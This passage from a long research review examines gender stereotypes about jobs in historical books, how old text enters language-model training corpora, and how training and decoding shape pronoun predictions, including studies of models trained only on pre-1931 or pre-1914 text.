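"Emotional", "protective" and "attractive" also made the top ten for the 1990s. "Hysterical" was in the top five in the 1920s but had fallen out of the top hundred by the 1990s. The newer list is less old-fashioned, but much of it still describes a mother, with "maternal" first and "caring" fifth.

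To find out when the change happened, the researchers correlated each decade's adjective scores with those of every other decade. The decades up to the 1960s resembled one another, as did those from the 1970s on, with a sharp break between the two groups. The break coincides with the American women's movement, and a statistical test showed that it was larger than the change between any other neighboring decades.

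The date of the break is less certain than the break itself. When Garg and colleagues repeated the test with jobs instead of adjectives, the largest change came between the 1980s and 1990s. When they built the embeddings a different way, it came between the 1970s and 1980s for both adjectives and jobs. All four versions put the largest change after 1960, which is compatible with the women's movement having had an effect, but only one closely matches the late 1960s.

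Words for competence, such as "intelligent", "logical" and "thoughtful", leaned strongly male in the 1960s and then moved toward women by about 0.005 per decade. At that pace, they would have become neutral shortly after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no significant change over the same period.

As a check, Garg and colleagues compared adjective scores with surveys from 1977 and 1990, in which people rated 230 adjectives as typical of men or of women. The scores and ratings were related, but the ratings accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in the scores. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what people thought about any one word, though an average over many words should be more reliable.

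### Other long-run studies also find a decline

In *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, Jones, Amin and colleagues (2019) studied text going back to 1800, using embeddings trained on Google Books. They describe the collection as more than five million books from over 40 university libraries, or about 4 percent of all books ever published. They measured how close male and female words were to career, family, science and the arts, rather than to individual jobs. Each subject had eight words, such as "salary" and "office" for career.

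The stereotypes weakened but did not disappear. In 2000, career and science were still more closely linked with men, and family and the arts with women. Over the two centuries, women became more closely linked with careers and men with families, while the older links between men and careers and between women and families stayed about as strong. Books seem to have added new roles for both sexes without dropping the old ones. If doctors and nurses followed the same pattern, books would include more women doctors, but "nurse" would stay as closely linked with women as before.

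The science result needs more caution, especially for the early decades. The eight science words include "Einstein" and "NASA", neither of which could have referred to science in 1800. Jones and colleagues took the lists from tests designed for living people.

Song lyrics, though written by very different kinds of writers, show a similar trend. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Consumer Culture* (Berger, 2022) analyzed a quarter of a million songs from 50 years and found that lyrics were less likely to link women than men with competence, although the gap had narrowed.

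Opinion polls provide a check that doesn't depend on embeddings. *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2020) combined 16 nationally representative American polls of 30,093 adults in total, conducted from 1946 to 2018. Over time, more people said that men and women were equally competent, which fits the shift in competence words in books. But people also became more likely to see women as the more affectionate and emotional sex, and the belief that men are more ambitious and courageous didn't change. So not all gender stereotypes have faded. The evidence for a decline is strongest for competence and for the link between women and paid work.

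Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022) have also used embeddings to follow stereotypes of social groups through 200 years of English.

Comparisons between countries show that a falling stereotype score over time isn't direct evidence that a society became more equal. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (Napp, 2023) used text in dozens of languages and assigned each language to the country that contributed most to its Wikipedia. Stereotypes tended to be stronger in the text of richer and more individualistic countries. In the web text, for example, the link between men and careers and between women and families was clear for the United States and absent for Bangladesh. Stereotypes were also stronger, though less consistently, where men and women were more equal in other ways. Crawfurd and colleagues found that schoolbooks mentioned women more often in countries where women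 had stronger legal rights. Both results can be true, because a book can mention women often and still show them mostly at home.

### Rare words and changing libraries

A word's vector starts out random, and each appearance of the word moves it a little. A word that appears only a few hundred times in a decade gets few adjustments, so a handful of authors and the random starting point can strongly affect where the vector ends up. "Statistician" was among the ten most male-leaning jobs in the 1920s, among the ten most female-leaning in the 1970s and 1980s, and in neither group in the 1990s. An unstable vector is the simpler explanation for these shifts, though attitudes to statisticians may have changed that much.

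Garg and colleagues dropped 70 of the 300 adjectives from the survey comparison because they were too rare. They also checked that the words behind the male and female averages were about equally scattered in every decade, so a change in the quality of those averages can't explain the trends. These checks give good support to results averaged over many jobs or adjectives, but little to results for a single uncommon job, whose vector may still be unstable.

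The results also depend on the choice of words. On a related test, an analyst can make even "door" come out as male or female by carefully picking the comparison words. Garg and colleagues answer this kind of objection by noting that they used large public word lists and embeddings without tuning them, and that other lists and random subsets of the words gave similar results.

A change in the mix of books is harder to rule out. Suppose that in every decade, writers of medical manuals use "he" for 90 percent of doctors and novelists use it for 60 percent. If manuals make up 70 percent of the mentions of doctors in one decade and 30 percent in a later one, the overall share of "he" falls from 81 to 69 percent. Someone looking only at the totals would report a weakening stereotype, although neither group had changed how it wrote about doctors.

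Garg and colleagues describe their historical collection as balanced by genre, and say that its creators took special care to avoid selection problems. COHA does keep fiction and nonfiction in balance over time, but it has only about 410 million words, while the American part of Google Books has more than 130 billion, according to Stanford News. If someone simply pooled the two, COHA would supply about 0.3 percent of the words, far too little to correct a shift in the Google Books text. No random sample of everything written in English since 1800 exists, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that university libraries chose the books they studied, which may have introduced a bias of unknown size.

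In modern text, the choice of source can affect the results. Napp measured the same stereotypes in Wikipedia and in web text for the same languages, and the two sets of results correlated at only 0.59. The decline over time is more convincing because song lyrics and opinion polls show the same trend for competence, and changes in library purchases could not have affected either.

### One number for three kinds of sentence

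Each decade's embedding has a single vector for "nurse", which combines descriptions of the workforce, grammatical habits and opinions about who ought to do the job. A high score could come from any mixture of the three, and more text wouldn't separate them.

Garg and colleagues used ratings of 44 jobs by online workers in the United States, who judged how strongly each job was stereotypically male or female. The ratings matched the jobs' gender scores in the Google News embedding better than the census did, with an r squared of 0.655 against 0.452. When the researchers used both to predict the scores, the ratings still mattered, but women's share of the job no longer made a significant difference. Jobs that the workers rated as more female than the census would suggest also tended to score as more female in the embedding.

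This is good evidence that modern news text contains stereotypes as well as employment statistics, though it doesn't separate beliefs about who does a job from beliefs about who should. It applies only to modern text, because the workers gave their ratings in the 2010s and nobody asked readers in 1950 to rate the same jobs. For the older decades, Garg and colleagues can compare job scores only with the census. They describe that match as a sign that the embeddings capture something meaningful, and they call their study of changing stereotypes exploratory and say it doesn't establish causes.

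## How old text enters training data and shapes a model's predictions

Anyone who measures stereotypes decade by decade needs to know when each book came out. Companies that train language models mainly need a lot of text, and most of their corpora don't record when it was written. A few open corpora allow an estimate of how much of their text is old, and the share ranges from about 2 percent to nearly all of it, depending on who assembled the corpus and why.

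### Where the old text comes from

Old text enters training data most directly through library scans. Google started scanning Harvard's books in 2006, and in 2025 Harvard released the text of 983,004 volumes with no known copyright. They contain about 242 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes as units. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) report in *Institutional Books 1.0* that 61 percent of the scanned collection dates from 1820 to 1920, and 37 percent from 1880 to 1910. They describe almost all of the collection as historical and warn users to expect sexism, racism and colonial attitudes in it.

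Other groups combine texts from many libraries. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about 2 trillion tokens in many languages. Of these, 886 billion come from out-of-copyright books, newspapers and magazines, many of them from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The Internet Archive supplied about 2 million books.

Journal archives supply a great deal of medical prose, but most of it is probably recent. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus built entirely from public-domain and openly licensed text. Research papers from a collection that starts in 1970 make up 27 percent of the training mix, and about 2.4 million of those 6.3 million papers deal with medicine. Few papers from the 1970s are likely to qualify for the corpus, because the main open licenses come from Creative Commons, which issued its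 first ones in 2002.

Old text also reaches the web through reprints and quotations. Google's patent archive contributed more text to C4, a widely used web corpus, than any other website. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that many of its patents were scanned from paper. Quotations are harder to spot. The 2001 ethics article, for example, quotes the phrase "his attendance" from the American Medical Association's code of 1847, so the phrase now appears on a twenty-first-century web page. Software that removes duplicates wouldn't catch this. Kandpal and colleagues treat two documents as duplicates only if they share more than 90 percent of their 20-word sequences, so their method would remove a second copy of a whole book but not a quoted paragraph.

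Finally, people still write new text that follows the old pattern. The German medical comics in which 88 percent of the physicians were men date from 2002 to 2019. Language models now add text to the web too. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examined web corpora collected between 2013 and 2025 and found sharp changes in the later years, consistent with a rise in machine-written text. The study didn't look at gender, but text from a model that writes "he" for most doctors could end up in later models' training data.

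### How much of a corpus is old

| Corpus | Size in tokens | Evidence of age |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 156 billion | 92% of sampled pages estimated to date from 2011–2019 |
| Common Pile, as used in training | 1 trillion | 2.1% from four collections of old books |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion | 44% from out-of-copyright books and periodicals |
| Institutional Books | 242 billion | 61% of the scanned collection from 1820–1920, 32% without a usable date |

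The share of old books in the Common Pile training text depended heavily on the developers' choices. Four of the dataset's 30 sources consist of out-of-copyright books: a biodiversity library, American books from before 1929, a Library of Congress collection, and Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of free e-books. After cleaning, these four made up about 7.5 percent of the text by size. Kandpal and colleagues then trained small models on individual sources to see which were most useful, and set the proportions accordingly. They repeated many of the modern sources six times, used two of the old-book collections once, and used a quarter of the other two. That reduced old books to 2.1 percent of the training text. They left out all four collections in the last phase of training, which used about 38 billion tokens of the text they rated highest.

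Old text also appears in sources other than old books. The Common Pile includes patents going back to 1782, American court decisions from the last 365 years and British parliamentary debates from 1918 on. Together these make up another 7.5 percent of the training mix, which Kandpal and colleagues don't break down by date. Even if all of it were old, the total from all seven sources would be under 10 percent.

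Dolma, a corpus of about 3 trillion tokens, also contains books. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, searched Dolma for job titles and gendered words. They didn't sort the results by the age of the text, so their work doesn't show what share of the text is old.

For older commercial models, the closest public figure to the share of old text is the share of books of any age. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists it for well-known models up to that year: 24 percent for BERT, 16 percent for GPT-3, 13 percent for PaLM, 4.5 percent for the first LLaMA and none for GPT-2. These figures are only a rough upper limit on the share of old books, since a 1916 nursing manual and a 2012 novel both count as books.

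Dodge and colleagues studied the age of web pages in C4, which is based on a single crawl from April 2019. They picked a million addresses at random and looked up when the Internet Archive had first saved each page. They estimated that 92 percent of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, with a long tail written 10 to 20 years before the crawl. The archive had saved only about 65 percent of the addresses, and it sometimes saves a page many months after it appears.

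The method is also limited for studying old text because it dates the web page rather than the words on it. A 1905 nursing manual that a volunteer put online in 2014 would count as 2014. The 92 percent figure is therefore good evidence that most web pages are recent, but slightly weaker evidence that most web writing is recent. Still, reprints would have to be extremely common to reverse that conclusion.

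### How a text loses its date

The library catalog lacks an exact date for some volumes. A cataloger who knows only that a book is from the nineteenth century may enter "18uu", and Cargnelutti and colleagues had to treat such entries as undated. They also set aside all periodicals, because the catalog usually gives the years a journal ran instead of the year of each volume. Bound medical journals could therefore end up undated even though every issue has a date on its cover.

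Reprints cause a different problem, because an electronic edition can be dated a century later than the original book. Finding the original dates of Project Gutenberg's texts often takes research. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) describes how researchers who needed texts from 1750 to 1940 estimated publication dates from facts about the authors, Gutenberg's catalog and a language model's predictions. Different libraries' records also conflict. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) says the public-domain books were one of the most difficult and time-consuming parts of building the Common Pile, and that adding more will probably require merging and reconciling several catalogs.

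A web crawler records when it fetched a page. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compares the information attached to documents in ten large corpora. Its table has columns for when a document was collected and when it was added to the corpus, but none for when it was written. *Dated Data* (2024) likewise gives collection dates, which range from 2013 to 2020 for the web portion of a corpus called the Pile and from 2008 to 2023 for another corpus called RefinedWeb.

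A single scanned file can contain text from different periods. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took almost 98 percent of their training text from the Harvard scans. They had to remove library stamps, catalog numbers and donor notes that modern librarians had added. Another group's model of nineteenth-century London produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

When no record of a text's date survives, software can estimate the date from the wording, a task that *It's High Time* (2025) calls document dating. A study of stereotypes would need to use these estimates carefully. If the software treats "he" for an unnamed physician as a sign of age, it will date recent sexist text too early, and the results will seem to show that sexist text is old.

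### The copyright argument

In 2018 the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argued in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* that copyright law pushes developers toward biased text. A developer who copies recent books without permission risks a lawsuit, and licensing millions of works is impractical. This makes text without that risk attractive. Much of it is old, because copyright expires, and it reflects the attitudes of its time. Levendowski proposed relying on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a license. If fair use covers training, developers can choose newer and more varied works.

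The pressure she describes would apply unevenly to the twentieth century. American books published before 1929 were free to use in 2024, and the cutoff moves forward a year every January. A 1916 nursing textbook is therefore free to use, while a 1950 medical textbook stays in copyright through 2045 if its publisher renewed the copyright. The law thus steers developers toward books from the era of Florence Nightingale's pledge rather than the 1950s.

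The two large open corpora differ widely in how much old text they contain. Langlais and colleagues avoided copyrighted text, and 44 percent of their corpus is old, as we would expect from Levendowski's argument. Kandpal and colleagues followed similar rules, but old books made up only 2.1 percent of their training mix. This was possible because a lot of recent text is also free, including scientific papers, Wikipedia, government documents and computer code. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, although that estimate excludes the old books and court decisions. Copyright therefore limits which recent text developers can use, but it doesn't force them to use old books instead. Kandpal and colleagues also gave more weight to the sources that produced better models, so trying to build a capable model can reduce the share of old text even when copyright law encourages its use.

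A more basic objection is that most developers have not behaved as the argument implies. Kandpal and colleagues note that developers routinely train on copyrighted web pages. According to Langlais and colleagues, many models used Books3, a collection of digitized books, before legal challenges led to its removal. They put the training data of recent large models at 14 to 36 trillion tokens. Adding all 886 billion tokens of old text in Common Corpus to a collection that size would make old text only about 2 to 6 percent of the total. The largest models have been trained mainly on web text, most of which is recent.

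The argument for training on old text could grow stronger if recent text becomes harder to get, because nobody can withdraw permission to use a book from 1890. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that websites' terms of service already restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4.

Developers who use old text can filter it. Langlais and colleagues argue that training on it unfiltered would reproduce and spread harmful language, and they built a program to detect such language. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes how they trained the program on 2 million samples of out-of-copyright text that a language model had labeled, including 250,000 each from American books and newspapers. Such a filter might well catch the medical school dean's remark that women belong at home. It would be unlikely to catch "the physician should wash his hands", because the sentence isn't hostile to anyone,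 so most of the pronouns that link doctors with men would remain in the training data.

### Why predictions settle at the frequencies in the text

During pre-training, the software penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the word that actually came next. If the model gave "he" a probability of 0.9 and "she" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.11 when the next word is "he" and about 2.3 when it is "she".

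To keep things simple, count only the cases in which the word after "the doctor" is "he" or "she". Let *p* be the share of "he" in the text and *q* the probability that the model gives to "he". Then

average penalty = −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this curve is (*q* − *p*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *q*)]. It is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the penalty is smallest when the model's probability matches the frequency in the text.

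The same result follows from the individual adjustments. Each "he" in the text raises the model's score for "he" by an amount proportional to 1 − *q*, and each "she" lowers it by an amount proportional to *q*. The lower the probability the model gave a word, the more that word changes the score. Suppose the text has 57 cases of "he" and 43 of "she".

| Model's probability for "he" | Total push up | Total push down | Average penalty |
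|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57 × 0.50 = 28.5 | 43 × 0.50 = 21.5 | 0.693 |
| 57% | 57 × 0.43 = 24.5 | 43 × 0.57 = 24.5 | 0.683 |
| 70% | 57 × 0.30 = 17.1 | 43 × 0.70 = 30.1 | 0.721 |

At 50 percent, the upward pushes outweigh the downward ones. At 70 percent, the downward pushes are stronger, and at 57 percent the two cancel out. Training therefore penalizes a model whose predictions are either more or less stereotyped than its text. A developer who wants 50 percent has to change the text or add some other kind of training.

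Real models only come close to this balance. Most long passages occur just once, so the model has no frequency to match and has to generalize from similar passages about physicians, surgeons and dentists. But its predictions depend on all the text it has been given so far, including signs of when that text was written.

### Mixing old text with new

Suppose that "he" follows "the doctor" 95 percent of the time in old text and 55 percent of the time in new text. These numbers are invented. If 5 percent of the training text is old, the blend is

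0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 55% = 57%.

With 30 percent old text it is 67 percent. Each additional percentage point of old text adds 0.4 points to the share of "he".

This assumes that the model can't tell which kind of text it is continuing. Often it can. "The doctor alighted from his carriage" is much likelier in an old novel than on a hospital website. If the wording of a prompt is ten times likelier in old text than in new, the old text counts ten times as heavily. With *s* for the share of old text in the corpus, its share among the passages that resemble the prompt is

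10*s* ÷ (10*s* + 1 − *s*).

For *s* = 0.05 this gives 0.5 ÷ 1.45, or about 34 percent. The prediction for "he" then rises from 57 to about 69 percent.

| Share of old text | "He" after a neutral prompt | "He" after an old-fashioned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 55% |
| 2.1% (as in the Common Pile) | 56% | 62% |
| 5% | 57% | 69% |
| 30% | 67% | 87% |
| 44% (as in Common Corpus) | 73% | 90% |

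A prompt with modern wording has the reverse effect. If the doctor in the prompt is logging in to a video call, and that wording is ten times more likely to appear in new text than in old text, a corpus with 5 percent old text gives about 55 percent, nearly the same as a corpus with none.

In the 5 percent case, deleting every old document would lower the probability of "he" after a neutral prompt from 57 to 55 percent. Most of the bias toward "he" would remain because the new text favors it too. In this example, old text matters much only when it makes up a large part of the corpus or when the prompt sounds old. Two researchers could therefore test the same model with differently worded prompts and disagree about how much it had absorbed from old text.

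For predictions about doctors, the relevant figure is old text's share of the sentences about doctors, which may differ from its share of all words. Old text could make up 2 percent of a corpus but 10 percent of its passages about nursing, if the scanned books included many nursing manuals. None of the published figures for these corpora give old text's share by topic.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the age of a model's training text affects its performance. Longpre and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on versions of C4 collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then trained each one further on specific tasks with news, Twitter posts and scientific papers, and tested it on material from different years. Each year between the pre-training text and the test material lowered the larger models' scores by an average of 0.4 points, even when the further training used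 material from the same year as the test. A mismatch between the further training and the test lowered scores more, by about 2.8 points a year.

The effect of the pre-training date was clear in models with 1.5 billion parameters and mostly absent in models with 20 million. Longpre and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to time information. If so, the old-fashioned prompt in the example would be more realistic for large models than for small ones. The experiment covered a nine-year range and didn't measure pronouns, so it provides little evidence about how a model handles text from 1900.

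### How choosing words can exaggerate a small lead

A trained language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a separate step chooses one. The simplest method always picks the most likely word. If the training text uses "he" 57 percent of the time and "she" 43 percent in a given context, this method writes "he" 100 percent of the time, even though the model learned the frequencies correctly.

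Always picking the likeliest word is one cause of amplification, which means output that is more lopsided than the text the model learned from. It could explain why the teacher's thirty hospital stories all had male doctors. If the software had picked pronouns at random, with a 57 percent chance of "he" each time, about 17 of the thirty doctors would have been men, and the chance of all thirty being men would have been about one in 20 million. If it picks the likeliest word every time, all thirty are certain to be men as long as "he" is even slightly the likeliest pronoun in each story. The first pronoun usually determines the doctor's gender for the whole story, because the model matches later pronouns to it.

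Most chatbots use methods in between. Thaler and colleagues tested four common settings:

- Drawing words in exact proportion to their probabilities leaves 57 percent at 57 percent.
- Lowering a setting called temperature to 0.7 raises each probability to the power of 1 ÷ 0.7 and rescales the results, which moves 57 percent to about 60 and 69 percent to about 76.
- Keeping only the 40 likeliest words makes no difference to the balance between "he" and "she" if both are among the 40.
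- Keeping only the likeliest words that together reach 90 percent makes no difference at 57 percent. At 95 percent, "he" reaches the limit alone and "she" disappears completely.

The last method's effect is harmless when a stereotype is mild but severe when it is strong. In the invented example, a model trained on 44 percent old text and given an old-fashioned prompt would give "he" a probability of 90 percent, which is right at the threshold.

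The way a model picks words from its predictions can't be the only cause of amplification. Thaler and colleagues found slight amplification in the model OLMo 7B under every setting they tried, including the one that draws words in exact proportion to their predicted probabilities.

### Where gender and job meet inside a model

A model that gives "his" a higher probability than "her" after "The doctor finishes" must connect the job with a gender in its internal numbers. In the word embeddings that researchers use for old books, each word has one fixed vector. A modern language model computes a new vector each time a word appears, using the words before it, so "doctor" can have a different vector in every sentence.

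An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, looked for gender in these changing vectors. They studied Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo and Phi 3.5, four freely available models with 3.8 to 8 billion adjustable numbers. They took nine pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences for each word. They then swapped each word for its partner to make a second copy of every sentence. Both words in a pair therefore appeared in the same 6,000 sentences, so any difference between their average vectors had to come from the words themselves. Finally, they calculated the direction that best captured the differences within the pairs. It accounted for 32 to 42 percent of the variation, which in most of the models was far more than any other direction.

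They used this direction to score 470 American first names, ranging from almost entirely male to almost entirely female. A name's score is the dot product of its vector and the gender direction, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. To check the scores, they trained simple programs to guess whether a name was mostly male or mostly female. For Llama, the guesses were right about 75 percent of the time, whether the program had the name's whole vector or only its score. For Mistral, they were right 74 percent of the time with the whole vector and 68 percent with only the score. The score therefore held most, but not all, of the vector's information about gender. The scores also rose with the share of women among Americans with each name.

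The researchers next tested the effect of jobs by giving the models short questions of the form "Jordan is a nurse. Is Jordan male or female?" They used all 470 names and 28 jobs, with "person" as a neutral comparison. These models process text from left to right, so the vector for the first "Jordan" can't reflect the job, but the vector for the second can. From the first mention to the second, jobs held mostly by women moved the name's vector toward the female side, and jobs held mostly by men moved it toward the male side. The models' answers moved the same way. Names that both men and women use moved most. Strongly male or female names mostly kept their gender whatever the job, except in OLMo.

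An and colleagues then tested the reverse, whether a name affects the job a model guesses. For each job, they took 135 real biographies of women and 135 of men and removed the names and pronouns. They inserted each of the 470 names into each biography and asked for the person's occupation, about 3.5 million questions per model. Since the rest of the biography stayed the same, any difference in the answers had to come from the name.

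One biography described a pastor who wrote daily devotions for sports fans. Llama answered "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan, and "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Margarete. For a dietitian's biography, it answered "dietitian" when the name was Bonnie and "personal trainer" when it was Hunter. Over all 470 names, the correlation between how female a name was and how often Llama named the correct job was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors. This kind of error could affect an applicant for surgical training, because the model gave different answers for people with identical records.

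The internal scores only partly predicted these errors. For each job, An and colleagues measured how strongly a name's internal score was related to the probability the model assigned to the correct job, and how strongly the name's gender was related to correct answers. Across the 28 jobs, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nurses and physicians were among the exceptions. The models' answers for nurses depended on the gender of the name, but the internal measure did not show this. For physicians, the internal measure suggested a bias that did not appear in the answers.

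The false alarm for physicians may have occurred because the test counted only the most likely job. A name can shift the probability of "physician" by a few points without changing which job ranks first. Counting only the top answer exaggerates a small lead when two options are close, and hides a small shift when one option is far ahead. The miss for nurses is more troubling, because the bias must reach the answer by some path that a single gender direction doesn't capture. An auditor who checked only that direction would have missed these models' bias about one of the most stereotyped jobs.

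The study has other limits. It treats gender as a single scale from male to female, and it covers only fairly small models, most of which had gone through post-training. Its measurements of the models' internals are also correlational, since the researchers never changed a vector to see whether the answer would change.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, changed the models themselves. They trained small helper networks to adjust part of a model until a stereotyped sentence, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", was about as probable as its opposite, with "determined" in place of "soft". To limit side effects, the helper networks also had to leave the probability of nonsense sentences, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys", unchanged.

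Before the change, Llama 3 preferred the stereotyped sentence in 72 percent of the gender tests. Afterward it did so in 49 percent, where 50 would mean no overall preference. The researchers edited only one layer in each of the model's last two blocks. The stereotype may not have been stored there, since a change close to the output can cancel something that earlier layers supply. After the edit, Llama 3 also preferred sensible sentences to nonsense less often in the gender tests, down 13 points from about 96 percent. In Gemma, a smaller model, a similar reduction in stereotyping came with a drop of about 5 points.

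## Models trained only on text from before a cut-off year

A history model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen cut-off year. When a model trained on both old and modern text uses "he" for a doctor, it is hard to tell which text it learned that from. In a history model, a job stereotype comes from the text of the period, from later text that the filters missed (known as leakage), or from post-training.

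A history model can show that old text is enough to teach a stereotype, but not that today's chatbots learned theirs from old text, because new text may also be enough. To settle that, a researcher needs a second model that differs only in its training text, and one such pair exists. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, a history model trained on text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, trained on web pages. The project's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons.

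A researcher could give both base models the words "The doctor finishes" and compare the probabilities each gives to "his" and "her" as the next word. If both favoured "his" by the same amount, old books would not be needed to explain the preference. Nobody appears to have published that comparison. The models' developers compared them on language understanding, numeracy, general knowledge and programming.

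Asking a modern model to write as if it were 1905 works badly, though it would take fewer resources than training a new one. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, tested this with Polish spelling. Many Polish periodicals before 1918 used the ending -cya where later print has -cja. Kocur gave two modern Polish models a heading that announced a newspaper excerpt from 1905 in the spelling of the day. The models still used the modern ending about 97 and 98 percent of the time, much as they had without the heading. Placing four real period passages before the prompt lowered the rates to 45 percent in one model and 77 percent in the other. With the same passages, Kocur's own history model used the modern ending 3 percent of the time. A modern assumption about women doctors would be much harder to spot in a model's imitation of 1905 than modern spelling, which is easy to count.

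### Building TypewriterLM

Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly all of the text came from Harvard's Institutional Books. The rest was mainly British Library books, parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers and records of London criminal trials. Although the cut-off is 1913, most of the text dates from 1800 to 1900, so the model largely reflects nineteenth-century print.

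The team kept only the Harvard books with high scores for scanning quality. They removed library stamps, donor notes, web addresses and publishers' details. They built the tokenizer, the list of word pieces the model uses, from the old text alone so that no modern vocabulary could enter that way. They trained the model on about 2.6 passes through the corpus.

Turning a base model into an assistant can easily reintroduce modern text, because the example answers usually come from living people or current chatbots. Luo and colleagues built their answers from documents published before the cut-off. Apart from a short list of function words such as "the", every word in an answer had to appear in its source passage, and a program rejected answers that failed this test. Claude Opus, a modern model, then wrote questions to fit 1,000 of the answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge. The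 researchers used these pairs to train their own base model to write questions, which produced 287,860 more pairs after filtering.

The list of permitted function words includes pronouns, so the program would reject "television" but accept an answer containing "she" when the source passage had only "he". There is no evidence that this happened, but the gap is a good reason for anyone studying gender stereotypes about doctors and nurses to test the base model instead of the assistant.

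To check the cut-off, the researchers asked questions about 1,744 historical events. The assistant trained on the larger set of questions gave the right year and some other correct detail for 6.2 percent of the events before the cut-off and 0.1 percent of those after it. The second figure is only limited evidence that the corpus contained no later text, because a model that can recall only one in sixteen of the earlier events would probably miss most later ones even if accounts of them had leaked in.

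### Other history models

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, almost all from library books | 1913 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases | 1930 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| Sarkar's newspaper models | 110 million | American newspapers | several, from 1900 to 1963 |
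| Wieszcz-XIX | 349 million (largest version) | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish, mostly from periodicals | 1918 |

Levine and colleagues chose 1930 as Talkie's cut-off for copyright reasons. To teach Talkie to converse, they first trained it on question-and-answer pairs drawn from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and finally trained it on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. A group of economic historians built Ranke-4B, which has versions with different cut-offs. A historian could ask the same question about women's work to a version trained on text up to 1913 and to another trained on text up to 1946.

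The newspaper models, which Suproteem Sarkar released in 2024 as StoriesLM, are the best suited to a comparison over time. They are small models that predict a hidden word in the middle of a sentence. A researcher could hide the pronoun in "The doctor finished his rounds" and record the probability of "his" and "her" for each cut-off year from 1900 to 1963. The test would take little computing power, but nobody seems to have published results from it.

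The results would need careful reading, because each model's training text also includes the earlier years. Suppose that newspapers used "he" for 95 percent of doctors until 1949 and for 85 percent from 1950 on, and that every year from 1900 supplied the same amount of text. The corpus for the 1963 model would then contain

(50 × 95% + 14 × 85%) ÷ 64 = 92.8%.

A sudden fall of ten points in the newspapers would appear in the models as a slow fall of about two points. The single-decade embeddings that Garg and colleagues used don't have this problem.

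### What the models produce about women, men and work

There is little published evidence on this. No one seems to have published a systematic test of job stereotypes in any of the English models in the table.

Benjamin Breen (2026), a historian who tested Talkie before its release, reports an informal count in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* He asked Talkie 70 times for its profession, age and place of residence. The answers were overwhelmingly male, with professions such as "Physician", "Journalist", "Gentleman" and "Compositor". Breen notes that these match the well-off, literate people who published in English in the nineteenth century.

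Seventy answers are much better evidence than one, but Breen gives no figure for how many were male, and the result doesn't separate medicine from other professions. If almost every self-description is male whatever the profession, a male physician isn't evidence of a particular link between doctors and men. The schoolbook counts had the same problem.

Breen also asked Talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. When asked about the American president, it once named Buchanan and said Lincoln was expected to succeed him. Anyone who compared the doctors in Talkie's output with the workforce of 1930 could therefore be off by about seventy years. Breen suspects that the manuals used in post-training, one of them from 1859, shifted the conversational version toward the Victorian era. The manuals may also have affected the gender of its self-descriptions.

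The forum thread *On what data is it trained?* quotes the Ranke-4B project's invitation to imagine interviewing thousands of educated people from 1913 about subjects that include "gender roles". This is a use the builders hope the model is good for, not a finding.

The TypewriterLM paper includes some single samples of model output, none about gender. Luo and colleagues asked the model the same question about the meaning of each of nine words. Its definition of "train" mentioned a locomotive, and its definition of "coach" mentioned two horses. They call this a preliminary exploration and warn that the prompt can affect which meaning the model gives. "Nurse" would need the same care, because in nineteenth-century English the word also meant a woman who looked after or breastfed other people's children. Some of the link between "nurse" and women in a history model would come from that meaning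 rather than from hospital nursing.

A proper comparison between Talkie and its modern twin should also use both period and modern English, because wording alone may affect their scores. Luo and colleagues took a standard test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and rewrote about 2,000 of its questions in an older style. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while that of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, fell from 48.2 to 41.2 percent.

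### Prejudice that seldom appears unprompted

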